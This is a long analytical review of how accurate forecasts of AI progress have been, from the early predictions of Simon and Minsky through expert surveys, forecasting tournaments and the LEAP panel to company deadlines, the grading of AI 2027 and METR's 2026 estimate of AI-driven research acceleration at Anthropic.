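The best-known early predictions of human-level AI, made by two founders of the field, were much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Machines still can't do all the physical work people do, so the lateness ratio is already above 3. In the late 1950s, Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 40 years after the prediction,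 so that ratio is about 4.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The quoted forecast was wrong by decades, even if today's systems count as having that level of intelligence.

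Neither man was extending a measured trend or planning a specified product. Nobody could measure how far AI had come or how much remained, so these predictions are poor evidence about forecasts that rest on such measurements. Some can't be scored at all. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

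Simon and Minsky also weren't typical of their field. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey of 67 computer scientists. Their median estimate was that machines would reach adult human intelligence in about 50 years, around the early 2020s. That estimate no longer looks foolish. People remember the boldest predictions, so famous quotations make the whole field seem more optimistic than it was.

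Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to look beyond famous quotations in a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a collection of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like other people's, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those that could still come true. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that expertise had added little to the predictions.

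Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular suspicion, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. If this were true, predicted dates should cluster shortly before the forecaster's expected death, and older forecasters might be expected to give shorter waits. They found neither pattern, though people may still be wishful in other ways.

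The preference for dates about 20 years away resembles Platt's Law, which Alexander describes in *Through a Glass Darkly* as the observation that people always forecast transformative AI about 30 years ahead. He suggests that such a date sounds hopeful but not naive, and that the forecaster will probably have retired before it arrives.

Always predicting the same wait like this produces errors in both directions. Suppose forecasters always say 20 years, and the technology arrives in 2040. A forecast made in 1980 is 40 years too early, one made in 2020 is exactly right, and one made in 2035 is 15 years too late. Until the technology arrives, we can only score the forecasts that were too early. We would therefore see a long run of failed AI predictions even if the most recent ones were too cautious.

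### Amara's saying

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, is usually credited with saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This would happen if people expected the effect to grow by a fixed amount each year when it actually grows by a fixed percentage. Suppose they expect it to rise by 10 units a year, but it starts at 1 unit and grows by 60 percent a year. They expect 50 units after five years and get about 10. They expect 100 after ten years and get about 110, and the underestimate grows every year after that.

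Lin (2026) applies the saying to American military technology. He attributes short-term optimism to the planning fallacy, the military's "can-do" culture, competition between the services, and managers who exaggerate to win funding. These are plausible causes of overestimation, but they don't explain why the same people would later underestimate a technology.

The scored forecasts give the saying little support. If it applied to dates, short-range forecasts would tend to be too early and long-range ones too late. Mullins plotted timing errors against how far ahead each forecast was made and found no such pattern, though all the forecasts she plotted were for at least ten years ahead. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead and still expected too much in most fields. Solar forecasters expected too little even over four or five years.

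Amara's saying, however, is about effects, and it fits the slow spread of electricity through factories fairly well. But supporting examples are easy to find because the technologies we still discuss are the ones that eventually mattered a great deal. Kahn and Wiener's contemporaries also expected undersea colonies, which they overestimated in the long run as well as the short run.

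## How surveys and tournaments have predicted AI progress

Most of the famous old predictions about AI gave no probabilities, and many lacked clear criteria for success. Since 2016, several groups have collected forecasts that have both, mostly from people with no product to announce. The dates predicted in 2016 were too early about as often as they were too late. Dates predicted since then have mostly been too late, at least for tests of what AI can do.

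### The expert surveys of 2016 and 2022

In the 2016 survey that included the question about truck driving, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. Alexander compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened by 2023. He counted six that came early and six that were late or overdue, though the dates in his table seem to put eight in the second group. AI could write the essay in 2023, the year the researchers had expected.

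Five of the six tasks that AI could do earlier than forecast involved language or code, such as transcribing speech or writing simple Python programs. The tasks that ran late included folding laundry, telephone banking and three kinds of video game.

About 740 researchers answered when Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and only 45 of them had taken part before. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023. All nine came before their median dates in the new survey, but the earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late yet.

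A better test uses the dates by which the researchers gave AI only a 10 percent chance of reaching each milestone. If those estimates were accurate, AI should reach about three of the 32 milestones before their dates. It had already reached eight before theirs.

Those eight milestones were not independent, though. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended, accounted for five of the nine milestones, and the researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. Three others had happened before the survey began. The researchers expected it to take until 2027 for AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program had beaten one of its champions in 2019. They may not have followed poker, or they may have assumed nobody would ask about something already done.

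Alexander suspects that the habit behind Platt's Law, predicting about the same wait whatever the year, also affected these answers. The two surveys were six years apart, and the median date for a typical milestone moved three years later between them. If respondents had predicted the same wait both times, it would have moved six years.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation, the median was 2138, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that by 2023 the date for every task had moved earlier, to 2047. According to the review, such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.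 If so, AI researchers as a whole expected slower progress than the surveys suggest.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Its organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other, but also asked many short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. The table shows the probability that superforecasters and experts gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

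| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results all reflect the same general improvement in language models, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' odds would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If they were perfectly linked, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, and the superforecasters' miss would be bad but not astonishing.

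The same forecasters expected too much from climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the participants weren't underestimating new technology in general. But the climate questions were about the price and output of industrial plants, so they are more like questions about deployment than capability.

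Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to how many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

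### Predicting a famous proof

The largest error in any of these surveys was about mathematics. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, something like one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for those seven problems in 2000.

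Todd reports that AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The researchers had expected a result like the Navier–Stokes solution to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months, a lateness ratio of 0.06.

Grace's respondents had made a similar error. In 2016 their median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. AI had done this by 2026.

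A panel of experts did somewhat better in August and September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, rising to 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Todd, a panel member, gave it 7 percent by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

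Many of the panelists who gave low odds took the outside view, pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution by the end of 2027 would be about 9 percent, almost exactly the median expert's forecast. The base rate was correct, but it was based on human mathematicians, and AI was quickly getting better at mathematics. Panelists who gave high odds mostly ignored the base rate. They cited the fast improvement in test scores and a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

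Some panelists gave low odds because nobody can collect a Millennium Prize until at least two years after publishing a solution, which they thought ruled out the early dates whatever AI achieved. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, has a similar technicality, because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

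### One-year forecasts for 2025

Another group made much more accurate forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most found it through social media or a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped score their forecasts for the end of 2025.

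| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
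| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, which changed two of the starting scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact partly because two errors offset each other. The median was about 30 percent below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 percent above it among those who answered after.

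For Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that their models could carry out real attacks. Others didn't extend the existing trend. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks during the year.

Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80 percent sure contained the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained it, which is close to the intended 80 percent. For revenue, only 58 percent did. The survey's starting figure for revenue was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling even an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

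Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate. Those who expected them later were very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The LEAP panel

The odds on the Millennium problems came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

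In the first round, when the best FrontierMath score was 19 percent, the median expert expected 31 percent by the end of 2025, 55 percent by the end of 2027 and 75 percent by the end of 2030. The public's medians for the same dates were 27, 38 and 50 percent. According to Todd, AI scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. AI therefore passed 75 percent within about 13 months, while the median expert had expected that to take more than five years, which gives a lateness ratio of roughly 0.2. The median expert had also given only a one in four chance of a score above 93 percent by the end of 2030.

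Most of the other questions that Todd and the institute have scored came out the same way.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, by the end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
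| Share of work done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

An AI model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the question opened on 20 April 2026. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR published a result more than twice as long. The median forecasts can turn out too high only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

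The programming result is less impressive than it looks because the test was small. The 33 percent figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and a reader commented below it that this was 5 problems out of 15. Todd gives 53 percent for the end of 2025, which would be three more problems on a test of that size.

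In the last row of the table, the forecasters underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth. Murphy and colleagues explain that they had told the panel that AI assisted 2 percent of work hours in late 2024, a figure that a later version of the same study revised to about 4.1 percent. The panel's forecast of 4 percent therefore meant doubling in a little over a year, but actual growth from the revised starting point was only about 40 percent.

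Todd also scored his own forecasts. His time horizon forecast, 6 hours by the end of 2026, was closer than most, but his 23 percent for LiveCodeBench Pro was too low. He says he predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The 2026 date may be a slip, because Murphy and colleagues list the question's dates as the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Also, 32 percent for 2026 would be lower than the experts' medians imply, yet Todd describes himself as more bullish than most. If he meant 2025, his forecast was 8 points too low, a much smaller error than if he meant 2026.

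He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His article covers only the questions he found interesting, so it is not a full review of the panel's forecasts.

By spring 2026 the panelists had become more bullish about AI's impact by 2040, and superforecasters' views had shifted more than experts'. They still expected human-level AI to take decades. They gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

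Murphy and colleagues asked experts on the LEAP panel to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid," and the average expert expected 23 percent. They wrote instead that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was sure that progress would be slower could still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid." After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*.

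### Where progress matched or lagged the forecasts

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd, who made the same prediction, says they were right. The prediction was fairly easy, because a forecaster who knew nothing about AI would also have expected little change in such a short time. But its accuracy means that the surprises in mathematics and programming did not bring equally large surprises in the wider economy.

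Some forecasts were too optimistic. The 2025 survey overestimated both AI's software repair scores and public concern about technology. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also be too high. Some of Grace's milestones were well overdue when Alexander scored them. Researchers in her first survey had expected AI to win at Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about mid-2021, but in 2023 it could do neither. In 2022, researchers still expected Angry Birds to be the milestone AI would reach soonest.

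The 2025 survey also included questions about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models might be. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance that the rating for models acting on their own would do the same, and both happened. But respondents gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened.

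Most forecasts of physical deployment have not yet resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the median expert expects self-driving cars to provide 7.3 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. The superforecaster expects 2.2 percent, mainly because he extended the recent growth rate. He also worries that an accident could lead regulators to hold the industry back for a year. If his forecast proves closer, the same experts who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics will have overestimated the spread of self-driving cars.

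### What benchmark questions can't show

People who write forecasting questions want tests whose results will change, not benchmarks on which every model will score zero for years or that models have already mastered. Benchmarks in surveys are therefore more likely than other tasks to be ones where AI is about to improve. Grace's list is less prone to this bias because it mixed essays and theorems with laundry, Lego and a 5-kilometre race, and its first set of forecasts had the most balanced record.

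AI companies also work hard to raise scores on well-known tests. Some survey respondents gave this as a reason to expect fast progress on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI agrees that companies do it. A model's score can then improve more than its performance on similar work outside the test.

The number of questions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at mathematics and at operating a computer, and Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its table are quite closely correlated. Several surprises in the same year may therefore provide little more evidence than a single surprise would, as with the carmakers' missed dates.

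We can already score the panel's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 only because the result came early, so counting it now makes the panel look too pessimistic. The forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this bias because we could score them once that date passed, whatever the result. The experts' error was much smaller there. They predicted 31 percent, and the actual result was 40 percent.

Most of the scored forecasts also looked only one to three years ahead. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate in the short run did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risks. The scores so far are therefore little help in choosing between someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2050.

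Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how useful a model will be. RE-Bench consists of seven well-defined problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models get more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. The survey results mostly support him. The main exception is revenue, which grew faster than even the survey's unusually bullish respondents expected. That growth suggests the models are useful, since customers don't usually pay for test scores alone.

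### Why the forecasters were slow

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He also often put his forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Moving an estimate toward the long-run average is usually sensible and close to what Kahneman and Tversky recommended, but here the average came from a period of slower progress that had ended.

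He also misread growth on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months. Someone who expects it to gain another 2 points every six months will predict 10 percent two years after the start, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will predict 32 percent.

A score can't double past 100 percent, so forecasters often use an S-curve instead, which is steepest in the middle. In the usual version, the logarithm of the odds rises at a steady rate:

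ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

Here p is the share of problems solved, t is time, and a and b are constants that the forecaster fits to past scores. The best FrontierMath score was 19 percent in April 2025 and 40 percent at the end of the year. Extending those two points in a straight line gives about 62 percent by the end of September 2026, and an S-curve gives about 67 percent. The actual score was at least 94 percent. On this benchmark over this period, the shape of the curve explains little of the error, and the main reason for it was that progress sped up again. Todd says he gave too little weight to that possibility as well.

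Giving more weight to the latest news does not reliably improve forecasts. After o3's large jump on FrontierMath, respondents to the 2025 survey slightly overestimated progress. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since, but he has had less than a year to test them.

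## Deadlines set by AI companies and the AI 2027 scenario

Unlike most of the panelists and survey respondents, the heads of AI companies have products to sell, so their forecasts resemble the launch dates of games and robotaxis more closely than other AI forecasts do.

### Seven company deadlines

Each lateness ratio below uses the last date the wording allows, which is generous to the company.

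| Who and when | Wording | Latest date | What happened | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | December 2025 | not at everything by December 2026 | above 1.5 |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | new voice mode for a first group of subscribers "in the coming weeks", planned for late June | June 2024 | rollout began on 30 July 2024 | 1.6 |
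| Musk, July 2024 | the Grok 3 model at the "end of year" | December 2024 | released on 17 February 2025 | 1.3 |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | December 2025 | disputed | 1.0 at most if coding agents count |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | "three to six months" until AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | true at Anthropic by October 2025, according to Amodei | 1.2 for Anthropic alone |
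| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | early 2027 | still open | none yet |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | met, according to OpenAI | 1.0 |

The two products were late by about as much as ordinary software. The other deadlines are harder to score because the wording is loose.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said AI was writing 90 percent of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it works with. If he meant only that code, his forecast was about a month late. If he meant all software, he missed by more, and we'd need a count of the world's new code to know how much.

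Altman's forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong because he said only "may". Whether it came true also depends on what counts as joining the workforce. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent struggled to get widespread use in 2025. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and programmers were handing it whole tasks.

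Musk's prediction missed its date if it is read as covering everything people do. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI was arguably already beyond human-level problem solving in mathematics, so someone who counted only mathematics could say that Musk was less than a year late.

OpenAI set itself the goal of building an AI research intern, decided what would count as one, and announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had succeeded. According to its later report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That performance seems to fit the description of an intern, though a stricter judge could have asked for more.

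Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI, which it also calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", is the most ambitious of the seven. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* disagrees mainly about the date. It calls the prediction very unlikely to come true, but considers AI at least that capable plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

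### How accurate company leaders have been

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades company leaders more harshly than the table does. By September 2026 the site had settled five of the 11 well-known predictions it tracks and marked four of those as missed, including Altman's, Amodei's and Musk's.

The other miss was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The site grades it on whether demand for radiologists fell, and their number grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023. But the number of people in a job measures deployment, and Hinton's prediction was about capability. He also said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, which was bad advice whether or not he was right about capability.

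The one forecast that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site credits it to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a bet on it with Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance at only somewhat above 16 percent and Christiano at 8 percent, so neither expected it. Christiano's error here was to expect progress too late, whereas he had expected robotaxis too early.

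Calling a forecast "missed" also doesn't show whether it came true a month late or never came true. By Todd's rule of thumb, which allows for such delays, anyone who expected things to take six to 18 months when company leaders said six would have done "pretty well". That range is a lateness ratio between 1 and 3.

Todd states this as a rule of thumb, and "pretty well" doesn't specify how many statements it fits. The scorable rows in the table fit the rule, but seven statements chosen partly for being famous are a weak test. The range is also wide enough to include most software projects. If we extended the rule to Musk's 21-month forecast, AI could become smarter than any human as late as June 2029 and the forecast would still fit.

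A few industry figures were right when most experts were too cautious. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* was at least as bold as the companies' deadlines and much more specific, though it was not tied to a product. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) attached numbers to dates so that people could check the scenario as time passed. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence over the course of 2027, the year they thought most likely.

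In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. To see how a pace multiplier works, take the value of the leading AI company. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, such companies reached $500 billion in June, after two months. OpenAI reached it in October, after six:

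pace multiplier = time taken in the scenario / time taken in reality = 2/6, or about 0.33

This multiplier is the inverse of the lateness ratio. A multiplier of 0.65 corresponds to a ratio of 1/0.65, or 1.54, which happens to be almost exactly the average for the IT projects in *Double Whammy*.

To adjust a date, we divide the number of months between the scenario's publication and that date by the multiplier. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21/0.65 is about 32 months, so it moves to December 2027. The end of 2027 moves to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the same range, then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

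The 65 percent averages some very different results:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025. The scenario had it rising from 72 to 85 percent.
- METR's time horizon for coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
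- The speed-up that AI gave to software research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start.

The last result may be too harsh. The AI Futures Project said its starting figure was too high because it had published the scenario before METR's trial found that AI tools slowed developers down. By its later estimates, AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as the group had first thought it was at the start, and the help had grown a good deal during the year, but from a lower base.

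The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. The median of the individual predictions would have given a multiplier of 84 percent, which would have moved the scenario's events from the start of 2027 only to May of that year.

By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75 percent, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Some of that rise may come from a change in method. The August grading dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and with them the SWE-bench miss. It also dropped late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had been mostly on pace, so it is unclear whether the change raised or lowered the average.

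By then, revenue was far ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. Some of the political events it predicted hadn't happened. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this.

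### Later, then earlier

The authors moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out. By January 2026, his median for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, was early 2032. The authors then started moving their dates earlier.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median | Main new evidence |
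|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | models based on coding speed-up and revenue |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That requirement is a matter of judgment and is harder to check than a doubling time.

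The August update added a simple model based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed at 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he also used a fuller model and other evidence.

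Much of the evidence on uplift comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR's work on developers suggests that people often overrate how much AI helps them. But if true uplift were 1.5 instead of 2, the model's date would move by only one doubling time, to October 2028. It would be a bigger problem if staff exaggerated more in each survey, because that would make the doubling time look too short.

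The medians make the forecasts look more precise than they are. In August, AI Futures Project members still gave very wide ranges. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90 percent chance by April 2030. Lifland's date for a 90 percent chance was October 2070.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the strongest evidence so far that AI was speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data, including results from unreleased models, and on about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

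METR mainly used an index that combines many benchmark scores, and compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on it before and after October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

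Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier figures were too low, the true increase was less than a doubling.

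METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

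Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Internal results from unreleased models make that harder to believe. They also show that a company may know about an acceleration months before outside forecasters can measure it.

Even a company may be slow to recognise that its own models have crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August assessment of its own models. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

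### Why the authors moved to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development much. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

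They named METR's report as the biggest single reason. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times as fast. In *AI 2027*, AI research doesn't speed up by that much until five months later. So real progress, which in August had been running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, was now ahead of its schedule.

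The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The August grading averaged benchmarks, revenue, computing power and several other measures, while the November comparison used only AI's effect on the speed of research. In February, that effect had been one of the areas where progress seemed furthest behind the scenario. It is also one of the hardest to measure, and the forecast is very sensitive to it.

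The group tried several ways to turn the new estimate into a date. Simple extrapolations of different trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. It also ran its full model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

That last date warrants caution. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. When something happens that a model rated as that unlikely, its structure may be wrong, and keeping its most extreme runs doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

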